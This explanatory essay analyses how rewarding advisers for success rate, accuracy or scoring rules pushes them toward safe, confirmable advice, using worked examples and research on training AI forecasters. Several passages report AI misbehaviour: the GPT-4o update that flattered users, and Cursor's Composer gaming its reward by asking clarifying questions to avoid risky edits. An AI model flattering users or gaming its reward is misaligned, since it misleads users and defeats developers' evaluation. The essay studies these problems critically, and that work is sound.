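# Why advisers rewarded for successful recommendations prefer safe advice to valuable advice

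## What it means to reward advice for coming true

School counsellors, investment officers and, more recently, AI models in training can be paid or judged by what happens after somebody follows their advice. Rewarding advisers this way can favour the wrong advice. Suppose a counsellor recommends where a pupil should apply first. The pupil wants to study engineering at a demanding university, which accepts about half of the applicants with grades like hers. A local college accepts nearly everyone and takes late applicants, so a refusal from the university would delay her by only a few weeks. She should clearly try the university first. But if the school judges the counsellor by the share of recommended applications that end in an offer, the counsellor does better by recommending the local college to her and every pupil like her.

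The case has three roles. The adviser (the counsellor) recommends an option. The user (the pupil) acts on the recommendation and lives with the outcome. The evaluator (the school) assigns the adviser's reward, although in other cases the user is also the evaluator. The recommendation comes first, followed by the action, the outcome and the reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study this sequence with a firm that hires an expert before a major strategic decision. The firm can base the expert's pay on the expert's prediction and what then happened, but not on what would have happened under a different decision. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) describes a similar position inside organisations, where an investment officer decides whether to take an acquisition to the committee, or an engineer decides whether to certify a technology that nobody has run at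 scale. The organisation sees the recommendation and later learns whether the project worked, but it does not see the specialist's evidence.

Ideally the evaluator would reward the value of the advice, meaning the expected utility of the recommended option to the user. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the user's own lights. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over everything that might happen, each weighted by its probability. For an option a with possible outcomes ω:

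V(a) = Σ P(ω | a) · u(ω)

An expected value is a probability-weighted average of money, exam marks or any other quantity. Expected utility is the same kind of average, but utility also reflects the user's attitude to risk. Someone who cannot afford to lose her savings assigns that loss a very low utility, so a gamble that pays well on average may have little value for her. The cautious option is therefore sometimes the best one, and an adviser who recommends it may be doing the job properly.

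Confirmable advice is advice that an evaluator will very likely judge successful or correct afterwards, regardless of its value. "Apply to the local college" is confirmable advice for every pupil in the school. Before the school began to score its counsellors on the share of applications that ended in an offer, that share may have been a fair sign of how well each counsellor knew the universities. Once the counsellors choose their recommendations to raise the share, it mostly measures their caution. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people, or a training process, optimise it.

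The analysis assumes that the adviser affects the outcome only through what it recommends. The counsellor does not telephone the admissions office, and her forecast does not itself change the pupil's chances. Some forecasts do change what they forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of inflation, where a prediction alters what consumers do and so alters inflation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that in such cases even a score built to reward honesty generally fails to do so. Even with those cases set aside, the adviser still influences the outcome by picking the option that the user then takes, and this is enough to cause the counsellor's problem.

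### Four rewards that look alike

People use "rewarding advice for its outcome" for at least four different arrangements, and the incentives differ.

Under a success-rate reward, an adviser receives a fixed amount each time the option she recommends meets a success criterion, and nothing otherwise. The counsellor is rewarded this way, and her criterion is an offer. The adviser does not have to predict anything. Her expected reward depends only on the probability that the recommended option will succeed, not on the size of the success.

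An adviser earns an accuracy reward when the outcome matches her prediction. Suppose the counsellor must add a prediction, "offer" or "refusal", to each recommendation. She now earns as much for correctly predicting a refusal as for correctly predicting an offer. Much of the training of current language models uses this kind of reward, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that such a reward targets only accuracy, and predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident.

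A scoring rule asks for more than a yes or a no. It is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probabilities she stated and the outcome that followed. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* describes a classroom version: students in some decision analysis courses take a multiple-choice exam in which they assign a probability to every answer instead of ticking one. The commonest rule for training forecasters is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and a stated probability p, the score is

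S = −(p − y)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities maximise the expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a line of algebra shows why. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability q, her expected score is

E[S] = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term penalizes the forecaster for stating a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only when p = q. A small change to the scoring rule can make it improper. For example, if the score is the plain distance −|p − y|, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by stating 100%.

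The second term, −q(1 − q), depends on how uncertain the event is, not on what the forecaster says, and it lowers the expected score most at even odds. A forecaster who has to answer whatever question she receives cannot change this term, but an adviser who also picks the option can reduce the loss by picking one whose result is easy to foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer build an extreme case, using a version of the Brier score that gives 1 to a certain and correct forecast. The best action spreads the outcome evenly over m possibilities, so an honest forecast for it scores 1/m on average. Another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, so an honest forecast for it scores 1. The expert therefore recommends the bad action, even though her forecasts for both actions are honest.

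Hindsight feedback is a rating that somebody gives after seeing the real or simulated outcome of the advice. The rating can reflect how good the outcome was. A pupil might give five stars to advice that got her into the university she dreamed of, but only three if it had got her into the local college. The average rating over many users tracks value only if stars rise in proportion to utility. If users give four or five stars to any acceptable outcome, the average becomes closer to a success rate.

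The table shows the differences by giving the same counsellor's expected reward for each of three recommendations to the same pupil. It rounds the college's acceptance rate up to 100%, assumes a 50% chance of acceptance at the university, and adds a third application that is certain to fail.

| Recommendation, with an honest forecast | Success-rate reward | Accuracy reward | Brier score | Hindsight feedback |
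|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local college, certain offer | 1 | 1 | 0 | Middling |
| Demanding university, even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | High after an offer, low after a refusal |
| Hopeless application, certain refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | Low |

The accuracy reward and the Brier score give the local college and the hopeless application the same score, because the outcome of each is perfectly predictable. Only the success-rate reward and the hindsight rating distinguish between them. The university is the best advice, but it scores lower than the college under every reward except possibly the hindsight rating.

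### Why developers want outcomes at all

Rewarding advice before its outcome is known also has problems. Developers commonly train language models for conversation by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters usually judge an answer immediately, so when the answer is advice, they have to guess how it would turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *RLHS*. In their account, an immediate rating represents the utility that the user expects given her beliefs at the end of the conversation, which the model's words have just influenced. An answer that leaves her too optimistic therefore scores well even if she later regrets following it. They propose showing the evaluator an outcome before she rates the answer. The outcome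 can come from a simulation, provided that the simulation does not depend on what the model told the user.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A small number of users had tried the update before launch and seemed to like it. OpenAI blames a combination of changes and says the clicks probably made the flattery worse, so the episode does not isolate their effect. It does show that a user's approval at the moment of rating is weak evidence that an answer is good. Three months later, OpenAI's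 *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced work on measuring long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue for "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tasted or how a student did in an exam. They contrast these with "human prejudgement", in which an expert approves or rejects a proposal before anyone has tried it. A model trained on such verdicts cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. This is a strong argument where advice is risky, because a cautious expert might reject an unusual option with a large payoff. But the signals they list range from profit and yields to "success" and "accuracy", which would reward an adviser for very different things. Profit grows with the size of the gain, while success, scored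 as yes or no, does not. Silver and Sutton expect a learned reward function to choose and combine signals to suit each user's goal, with the user's satisfaction correcting it over time. Whether their scheme rewards an adviser for larger gains therefore depends heavily on which signals the function chooses.

Outcomes are also harder to fake. A persuasive paragraph may sway a rater, but it has no effect on whether a central bank raises interest rates. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues that this makes cheating harder to get away with than in a simulation. A model that games a simulated test just gets a higher score, whereas a user with work to finish notices that the code is bad. Composer still found a way to game its reward at one point, learning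 to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because it was not penalized for code it had not written.

Rewarding advice for coming true also has a practical advantage. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) observes that the passage of time labels forecasts for free. A developer doesn't have to pay an annotator to check whether an election result matched a prediction, but does have to wait for the result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists sparse and delayed rewards as a difficulty of training on live events.

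### Language models already trained on outcomes

Most published work trains models to forecast public events, with a scoring rule as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters. Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with proper scoring rules and report a 27% better Brier score and half the calibration error, which is the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) set up training on questions whose answers nobody yet knew and filled in the rewards as the events resolved. The newest example, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), used 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket and had a model search the news and state probabilities at several dates before each event was settled. On later Polymarket events, the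 model's favoured answer was right on 50.5% of questions after training, up from 41.6%, and its Brier score improved by about a seventh.

The choice of formula affects how the trained model performs. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same starting model with several different rules and tested the versions on 965 new questions. The versions trained on the Brier score and on the logarithmic score, another proper rule, each did best on the rule used to train them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) added an accuracy reward to the Brier score, because the Brier score alone gave the model little incentive to get hard questions right when its confidence was low. The combination raised accuracy and left the Brier score on the validation questions unchanged.

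These systems are forecasters, and their incentives differ from an adviser's. In the forecasting experiments, the developers choose the questions, so a model cannot improve its score by predicting an easier event. Composer and the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on simulated purchases are closer to advisers, because their proposals help determine which outcome the evaluator sees.

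## How a success rate ranks options differently from their value

This example shows how much a user can lose when an adviser's reward is based on success rate and doesn't depend on the size of a success. A baker asks an adviser how to run her business next year. She could renew a supply contract with a local café, which has a 95% chance of earning her $10,000 and a 5% chance of earning nothing. She could start selling to supermarkets, with a 60% chance of earning $40,000 and a 40% chance of losing $5,000. Or she could open a second shop, with a 30% chance of earning $150,000 and a 70% chance of losing $20,000. The adviser knows these figures. The table calls the options Safe, Middle and Bold and gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

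| Option | If it succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (café contract) | 10 | 0 | 95% | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Middle (supermarkets) | 40 | −5 | 60% | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 5 = 22 |
| Bold (second shop) | 150 | −20 | 30% | 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 20 = 31 |

Suppose the evaluator counts any gain as a success and pays the adviser 1 for each. The adviser's expected reward is 0.95 for Safe, 0.60 for Middle and 0.30 for Bold, which reverses the ranking by expected value. Even an honest adviser who judges every option correctly therefore recommends Safe, and the baker gets 21.5 less on average than the 31 she could have had from Bold.

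The evaluator would not see the problem in the records either. With a hundred clients like the baker, an adviser who always recommends Safe has about 95 successes, and the clients gain about $950,000 in total. An adviser who always recommends Bold has about 30 successes, and the clients gain about $3.1 million. Anyone who compares the two success rates will conclude that the second adviser is bad at the job.

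### When the reward picks the wrong option

The general condition is simplest when a failure costs nothing. Let the safer option succeed with probability p₁ and pay g₁, and let the bolder option succeed with probability p₂ and pay g₂. The success-rate reward ranks the options by p alone, while their expected values are p₁g₁ and p₂g₂. The adviser therefore recommends the less valuable option when

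p₁ > p₂ and g₂ / g₁ > p₁ / p₂

Safe is about 3.2 times as likely to succeed as Bold, but Bold pays 15 times as much, which more than makes up for its lower chance of success. If failure cost nothing, Bold would be the better choice whenever it paid more than about 3.2 times as much as Safe, or roughly $31,700.

The possibility of a loss raises the payoff that the second shop needs to match Safe. The shop has a 70% chance of failing and losing the baker $20,000, which is an average loss of $14,000. A success must therefore bring in at least ($9,500 + $14,000) / 0.3, or about $78,300. The actual payoff of $150,000 is almost twice that.

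The reward does no harm if every option offers the same gain from success and the same loss from failure, because the option most likely to succeed is then also the best. A doctor choosing between two equally tolerable treatments for the same infection is close to this case. When payoffs differ by more than probabilities do, the reward can favor a worse option, and there is no limit to how much value is lost. If the second shop could earn $1.5 million instead of $150,000, its expected value would rise to $436,000, but the adviser's expected reward for recommending it would still be 0.30.

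### How the height of the criterion changes the advice

So far a success has meant any gain at all. If the evaluator raises the criterion, the same three options produce different advice.

| What counts as a success | Safe | Middle | Bold | The adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 95% | 60% | 30% | Safe |
| At least $30,000 | 0% | 60% | 30% | Middle |
| At least $100,000 | 0% | 0% | 30% | Bold |

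A success-rate reward favours whichever option is most likely to meet the criterion for success. When the criterion is low, that is the cautious option, but the reward has no built-in preference for caution. An adviser who can choose the criterion has an incentive to set it low.

Setting a high bar for success does not reliably lead the adviser to choose the option with the highest expected value, although the highest bar in the table happens to do so. Suppose the baker could also borrow money to buy out a struggling rival, with a 35% chance of earning $100,000 and a 65% chance of losing $60,000. The expected value is a loss of $4,000, so she would do better to leave the business alone. But under the $100,000 bar, the adviser prefers the buyout to the second shop, because 35% is more than 30%. A gain of $99,000 and a loss of $60,000 both count as failures, so the adviser has no reason to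 avoid the loss.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the mathematics of this recklessness in a 1960s book on how to gamble when one has to reach a fixed sum. Their gambler makes even-money bets until she reaches her goal or runs out of money. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) summarizes their main result. If each bet is more likely to lose than to win, the best strategy for reaching the goal is "bold play", which means betting all her money, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

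Formulas that Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives from the same work show how much the strategy matters. Let p be the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p the chance of losing it. A gambler who stakes one unit at a time, starts with x units and wants a units succeeds with probability

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

Suppose she has $25,000, needs $100,000 and wins 45% of her bets. If she bets $1,000 at a time, her chance of reaching $100,000 is about one in 3.5 million. If she plays boldly, she has to double her money twice, and her chance is 0.45², or about 20%.

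The difference comes from how much money she puts at risk in total. On each bet she loses 10% of the stake on average. She ends with either $100,000 or nothing, so her average final fortune is $100,000 times her chance of success. It must also equal her starting money minus her average losses. With T as the total she expects to stake, in thousands of dollars:

chance of success = (25 − 0.1 × T) / 100

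Bold play keeps T to 47.5, because she makes one bet of 25 and, if she wins it, one of 50. Betting $1,000 at a time takes about 250 bets on average, and she loses nearly all her money on them.

Now suppose an adviser recommends the stakes and receives a bonus only if the client reaches $100,000. The adviser will tell her to bet everything, because the bonus doesn't reward keeping the money she already has. She then has an 80% chance of losing all her money, and on average she ends with $20,250, less than the $25,000 she would have kept by not playing.

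A high goal does not always have this effect. If she won 55% of her bets, small stakes would get her to $100,000 about 99% of the time, and bold play only 30% of the time. Siegrist proves that the smallest allowed bet is the best one when the odds are not against the gambler. The danger arises when the adviser has no favourable route to the goal, or not enough time to use it. With only two bets left, even the gambler with a 55% chance has to stake everything on both. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* finds that bold play is also optimal in a continuous version of the unfavourable game with limited playing time. Schweinsberg shows that under some limits on bet size, a stake just below the boldest one can be better, but this does not make timid play a good strategy.

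Bold play is also cautious in some ways, since the gambler never stakes more than she needs and stops once she has reached the goal. An adviser with a fixed annual target has similar incentives. The adviser gains by recommending a long shot if the client is far below the target in December, but if the client has already passed it in October, the adviser gains nothing from further profit and has every reason to recommend taking no more risk.

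### Does caution suit the user?

The comparison so far has used expected value in dollars, and the baker may reasonably object to that. If her savings are $30,000, a failed second shop would take two-thirds of them, so the adviser who recommends the café contract may be looking after her.

A standard way to describe such a person is to let her utility be the logarithm of her total wealth. Losing half of her money then hurts as much as doubling it would please her. To compare the options, one can calculate the certainty equivalent of each, which is the amount of guaranteed wealth that she would find exactly as good as taking the risk. For Middle, she ends up with either 70 or 25, so the certainty equivalent is

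exp(0.6 × ln 70 + 0.4 × ln 25) ≈ 46.4

The table repeats the calculation for three bakers who have the same options but different savings, again in thousands of dollars.

| Savings | Safe | Middle | Bold | Best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.3 | 15.8 | Could lose more than she has | Safe |
| 30 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 23.8 | Middle |
| 300 | 309.5 | 321.2 | 322.8 | Bold |

For the baker with $30,000, the objection is right about Bold. The second shop has the highest expected value, but she would be better off doing nothing than opening it, since its value to her is 23.8, less than the 30 she already has. Safe is still the wrong advice, because Middle is worth about $7,000 more to her than Safe. The success-rate reward favours Safe for all three bakers. Safe is the right advice for the poorest one, but only by coincidence, since the reward doesn't depend on what a baker owns or how much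 a loss would hurt her.

A success rate can even favour options that a cautious person would hate. Suppose a friend offers the baker $5,000 to guarantee a loan. There is a 98% chance that the friend repays it and she keeps the fee, and a 2% chance that she loses $29,000, nearly all of her savings. Her certainty equivalent for the guarantee is $32,600, well below the $39,400 for the café contract. But the guarantee has the higher success rate, 98% against 95%, so the adviser prefers it. An adviser who searches through many options is more likely to find one like this.

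A more sophisticated defence of success rates draws on Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. They prove that anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, can be described equally well as maximizing expected utility or as maximizing the probability of meeting a target. If so, rewarding an adviser for the probability of success seems unobjectionable.

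The answer is that the target in their theorem is uncertain. The utility of an outcome x is the probability that x meets the target T:

U(x) = P(x ≥ T)

Suppose the baker's target is equally likely to lie anywhere between −20 and 150. The chance of meeting it is then about 17% with Safe, 25% with Middle and 30% with Bold, which ranks the options in the same order as their expected values. The size of the gain now matters because a gain of 150 meets every possible target, while a gain of 10 meets fewer than a fifth of them. Making low targets more likely than high ones represents a baker who dislikes risk. The equivalence requires the target to be statistically independent of the option's outcome.

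An evaluator with one fixed criterion puts all the probability on a single target. Utility is then 0 below the criterion and 1 above it, so a near miss counts the same as a disaster, and a narrow success the same as a fortune. Few people value money this way. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that organizations like targets because they are easy to formulate and monitor, which helps explain why evaluators still use fixed criteria so often.

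### When paying for success is right

Some users do have a single goal that matters far more than anything else. Bordley and LiCalzi contrast government contractors, who often have to meet exact specifications, with commercial firms, which have to guess what their customers want. A student who needs a pass to graduate and doesn't care about her grade is in the contractor's position. The baker is too if she must earn at least $35,000 next year to pay off a lender who will otherwise take the bakery, and nothing else matters nearly as much to her.

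In these cases, a lump sum for reaching the goal is a good reward. The adviser's expected pay is proportional to the probability that the user gets the one thing she wants, so they rank the options the same way. With the lender waiting, the adviser recommends Middle, which gives the baker a 60% chance of keeping the bakery. Even bold play at bad odds can be sound advice for someone who faces ruin if she falls short.

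The evaluator must still judge success by the user's own goal. If the baker needs $35,000 and the evaluator counts any gain as a success, the adviser recommends the café contract, which cannot earn her more than $10,000. The adviser then has a 95% chance of being rewarded, and the baker is certain to lose the bakery. An evaluator who applies one criterion to many users will make this kind of mistake for everyone whose goal differs from that criterion.

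### Taleb's distinction between forecasts and payoffs

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, makes a closely related argument about forecasting in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). He describes a trader who confidently tells a manager that the market will go up. The manager gets angry after discovering that the trader has bet on a fall, but the forecast and the bet are compatible. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%. An adviser rewarded for success rate would tell clients to buy, even though they would lose money on average.

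Taleb calls a forecast binary if it concerns only whether an event happens. Most real payoffs also depend on how large the event is. He points out that a new product or a venture capital investment may be worthwhile even with a very low probability of success, and that a financial option can be attractive with less than one chance in a thousand of paying off.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express the gap in a formula. Let X be a payoff, K a threshold and P(X > K) the probability of exceeding it. The part of the expected payoff that comes from outcomes above K is

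G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term counts every success as worth exactly K, and the integral adds whatever the successes are worth beyond that. For Bold, with a criterion of $30,000, the first term is 30 × 0.3 = 9 and the integral is 36, so Bold's successes contribute 45 to its expected value. An evaluator who counted each success as worth only $30,000 would miss four-fifths of that contribution.

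The integral matters more when extreme outcomes are more common. As K grows, it becomes negligible compared with the first term if the distribution is normal, but not if it is fat-tailed, meaning that very large outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Taleb considers distributions in which P(X > x) is proportional to x^−α for large x, and shows that G is then α/(α − 1) times the first term. With α = 2, successes are worth twice the threshold on average, and with α = 1.15, a value he uses in one illustration, they are worth nearly eight times the threshold. Taleb and colleagues add that a more skewed distribution can raise the total payoff while making successes less frequent, in which case an adviser seeking a high success rate would move away from the better options. Such an adviser can also end up favouring options that rarely lose but lose heavily when they do. Taleb and colleagues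 note that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable in the crash of 2008.

Taleb's main target was forecasting tournaments, in which participants state probabilities for events and receive Brier scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such tournaments to identify and train unusually accurate "superforecasters", and Taleb and two co-authors called the programme a masquerade. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that its organizers never claimed to measure extreme risks. They wanted to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments about near-future events, and chose questions that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being answered yes.

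Tetlock and colleagues argue that nobody can decide which dangers to prepare for without some view of how probable they are. They use a diagram to separate a forecaster's skill from the decision about when to sound an alarm. With rough figures for skill, a superforecaster who catches half of the real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of the harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster who catches the same share. Better forecasts therefore reduce false alarms, but they don't settle how many false alarms to accept. That depends on how much harm a missed threat would do, and Tetlock and colleagues leave that judgment to the policymaker.

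Taleb and colleagues reply that skill at estimating the probability "provides no information" about the payoff when the payoff is fat-tailed, and they ask for evidence that better probabilities help decision-makers. The two sides also disagree about a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), in which they agreed that yes-or-no bets capture most real exposures poorly. Tetlock and colleagues read it as recognizing that the two research programmes complement each other, while Taleb and colleagues read it as saying the opposite.

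For an adviser, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The baker's adviser knows what each option pays, so which one is best depends on the probabilities. If the second shop had a 15% chance of success instead of 30%, its expected value would fall from $31,000 to $5,500, making it the worst of the three. Here Tetlock and colleagues are right that accuracy is valuable. Taleb's objection has more force when nobody knows how large a success or a disaster could be, as with an investment in a start-up. Tetlock and colleagues concede that no one has tested whether their methods work for extreme risks. They also accept that such risks need a different kind of score, based on forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and fitted to the decision-maker's utility. Neither side defends ranking options by their probability of success alone, as a success-rate reward does.

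## Modest goals and vague claims

Advisers often have a say in how their advice will be judged. A consultant proposes the target for her project, and a forecaster chooses the wording of his forecast. Suppose the baker's adviser recommends an online shop and has to say in advance what it will achieve. The adviser believes the bakery's revenue has a 90% chance of rising next year, a 60% chance of rising by at least 10% and a 25% chance of rising by at least 30%. All three claims are about the same plan, but an adviser who earns a fixed amount for each claim that comes true will write "revenue will rise".

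The order of the three probabilities is a matter of logic. If revenue rises by 30%, it has also risen by 10%, so every outcome that makes the stronger claim true makes the weaker one true as well. When claim A implies claim B:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

Here the 90% chance of any rise in revenue is the sum of a 60% chance of a rise of at least 10% and a 30% chance of a smaller one. So an adviser can improve her success rate by making weaker claims, without learning anything more about bakeries. The rule doesn't apply when neither claim implies the other, as with "revenue will rise" and "the café next door will close".

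### Low targets

A modest prediction gives the baker less information about the same plan, but a modest target can also change which plan the adviser recommends. Suppose the adviser could instead recommend a small price increase, which has a 97% chance of raising revenue but only a 5% chance of raising it by 10%. If the target is a 10% rise, the adviser prefers the online shop, which has a 60% chance of reaching it. If the adviser can count any rise as success, they prefer the price increase, which has a 97% chance of success compared with 90% for the online shop.

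When the arrangement repeats, a big success can make the next target harder to meet. Suppose the adviser earns 1 for every year in which the bakery takes in more than it did the year before. One plan would lift revenue from $100,000 to $140,000 at once and hold it there. Another would make small improvements that raise revenue by 2% a year for five years. Over those five years, the first plan brings in $700,000 and earns the adviser 1, while the second brings in about $531,000 and earns the adviser 5.

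Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Soviet industry is the classic case. Planners tended to raise a factory's target after it beat the last one. Former Soviet managers told the economist Joseph Berliner in the 1950s that they hid spare capacity and avoided beating the plan by much. This evidence rests on their recollections. The same incentive arises outside central planning, wherever an evaluator uses past results to set the next target. Evaluators have good reason to do this, because past results are often the best evidence of what is possible.

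One remedy is to pay for the target as well as the result. Let t be the growth that the adviser promises and y the growth that follows, both in percentage points. The bonus could be

2t + (y − t) if y ≥ t

2t − 3.5 × (t − y) if y < t

For each extra point promised, the adviser gains 1 if the bakery still reaches the target and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. The adviser therefore does best by raising the target until the chance of reaching it falls to 60%, which here means promising 10%. Different rates would produce a bolder or more cautious promise. In the 1970s the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a Soviet bonus scheme of this form. Such a scheme works within a single year, but if a high promise or a good result leads the evaluator to expect more next year, the adviser again gains by holding back.

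### Popper's argument and Levi's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper saw a general conflict between being safe and being informative. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in 1934, he argued that a claim has more content the more it rules out. "Revenue will rise by 30%" rules out more than "revenue will rise", so it has more content and a lower probability. Anyone who wants high probability should therefore say as little as possible. "Revenue will rise, fall or stay the same" has a probability of 1 and gives the baker no information. Popper concluded that scientists should propose theories that rule out a great deal and then try hard to refute them, rather than look for probable theories.

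The argument counts against any evaluator who rewards only success. But content can't be the only goal either, because "revenue will rise by exactly 31.7%" has plenty of content and is almost certainly false. Popper relied on testing to eliminate such claims, but the baker has to decide before the claim can be tested.

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, treated the choice of what to believe as a gamble with two kinds of stake. Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces this programme to Levi's first book, *Gambling with Truth*, and *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) identifies truth and information as the two basic values in it. A simple form of Levi's rule gives a claim h the expected score

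P(h) + q × C(h)

C(h) is the information in the claim, and q, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight the inquirer gives to information. Levi measures information separately from probability. In the simplest version, the inquirer lists the possible answers to her question, and C(h) is the share of them that the claim rules out. If C(h) were 1 − P(h) instead, the score would equal q + (1 − q) × P(h). This rises with probability whenever q is below 1, so the empty claim would again score highest.

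For the bakery, the list might have four answers: no rise, a rise of less than 10%, a rise of at least 10% but less than 30%, and a rise of 30% or more.

| Claim | Probability | Information | Score if q = 0.2 | Score if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue will rise, fall or stay the same | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Revenue will rise | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| It will rise by at least 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
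| It will rise by at least 30% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A cautious inquirer says nothing, and the boldest inquirer Levi allows says that revenue will rise. A true claim scores at least 1 and a false one scores at most q, so Levi caps q at 1 to ensure that no false claim can score higher than a true one.

The result depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose the baker will hire an assistant only if revenue grows by at least 10%, so only two answers matter to her. "Revenue will rise" now carries no information because it rules out neither answer. With q = 1, it scores 0.90, while "at least 10%" still scores 1.10. An adviser who draws up the list can make a vague claim look informative, which is a good reason to let the user's decision define the question.

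### Wide ranges

An adviser who gives a range faces the same choice. Inflation of 2–20% is a safer forecast than 4–6%, and much less useful. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster ran a series of experiments on how people make this trade-off. For *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), they asked people to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later learns the truth. One aide puts federal spending on education at $20–40 billion and the other at $18–20 billion, when the true figure is $22.5 billion. Respondents said which aide they would rather consult again. Their choices fitted a model in which the quality of an estimate depends on how wide it is and on how large the error is compared with that width:

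relative error = |t − m| / g

where t is the truth, m the midpoint of the range and g its width. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested the idea in three more studies, in which people ranked estimates. One question asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The answer was 159, and respondents knew this when they compared two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". As Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, report, 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the truth.

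Levi's cap on q rules out this preference, but the preference is less strange than it sounds. The midpoint of the narrow range is 145, which misses by 14, and the midpoint of the wide range is 175, which misses by 16. Anyone who needs a single number therefore does slightly better with the narrow estimate, even though it is wrong. Levi's score counts a near miss the same as any other error, but most users would rather have a near miss than a range too wide to act on.

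People who produce estimates show the same tendency. In the 1997 experiments, three groups answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group of 44 students could choose how precise to be, from an exact figure to the whole possible range, and their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. A second group of 43 had to give ranges that they were 95% sure of, and these contained the truth 43% of the time. A third group of 44 gave a best guess with a margin of error, and their ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. The typical member of the second group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. The best-calibrated member would still have needed ranges 5 times as wide, which would turn an estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States into about 80–380 million.

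Yaniv and Foster think that people accept these misses because they want to be informative, but overconfidence could also explain them. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* agrees with Yaniv and Foster, though a comment below it concedes that most such studies do not pay participants in a way that makes an honest range the best answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) offer better evidence for the informativeness motive. They let respondents choose how precise to be, and found that people who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified. Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter asked people to guess a student's field from a description. Many chose a narrow category such as physics over a broad one such as natural science, even in a study where the broad guess had the higher expected payoff.

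So people do not automatically retreat to safe claims, but an evaluator who selects advisers by how often their ranges contain the truth will tend to select those who do retreat. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who give narrower ranges are right less often. The evaluator may also fail to notice expertise. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv compared information technology professionals with students on questions about the industry and about the students' university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An expert can use her knowledge to give a narrower range instead of a safer one, and an evaluator who looks only at how often she is right gives her no credit for that.

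### Ratings before and after the outcome

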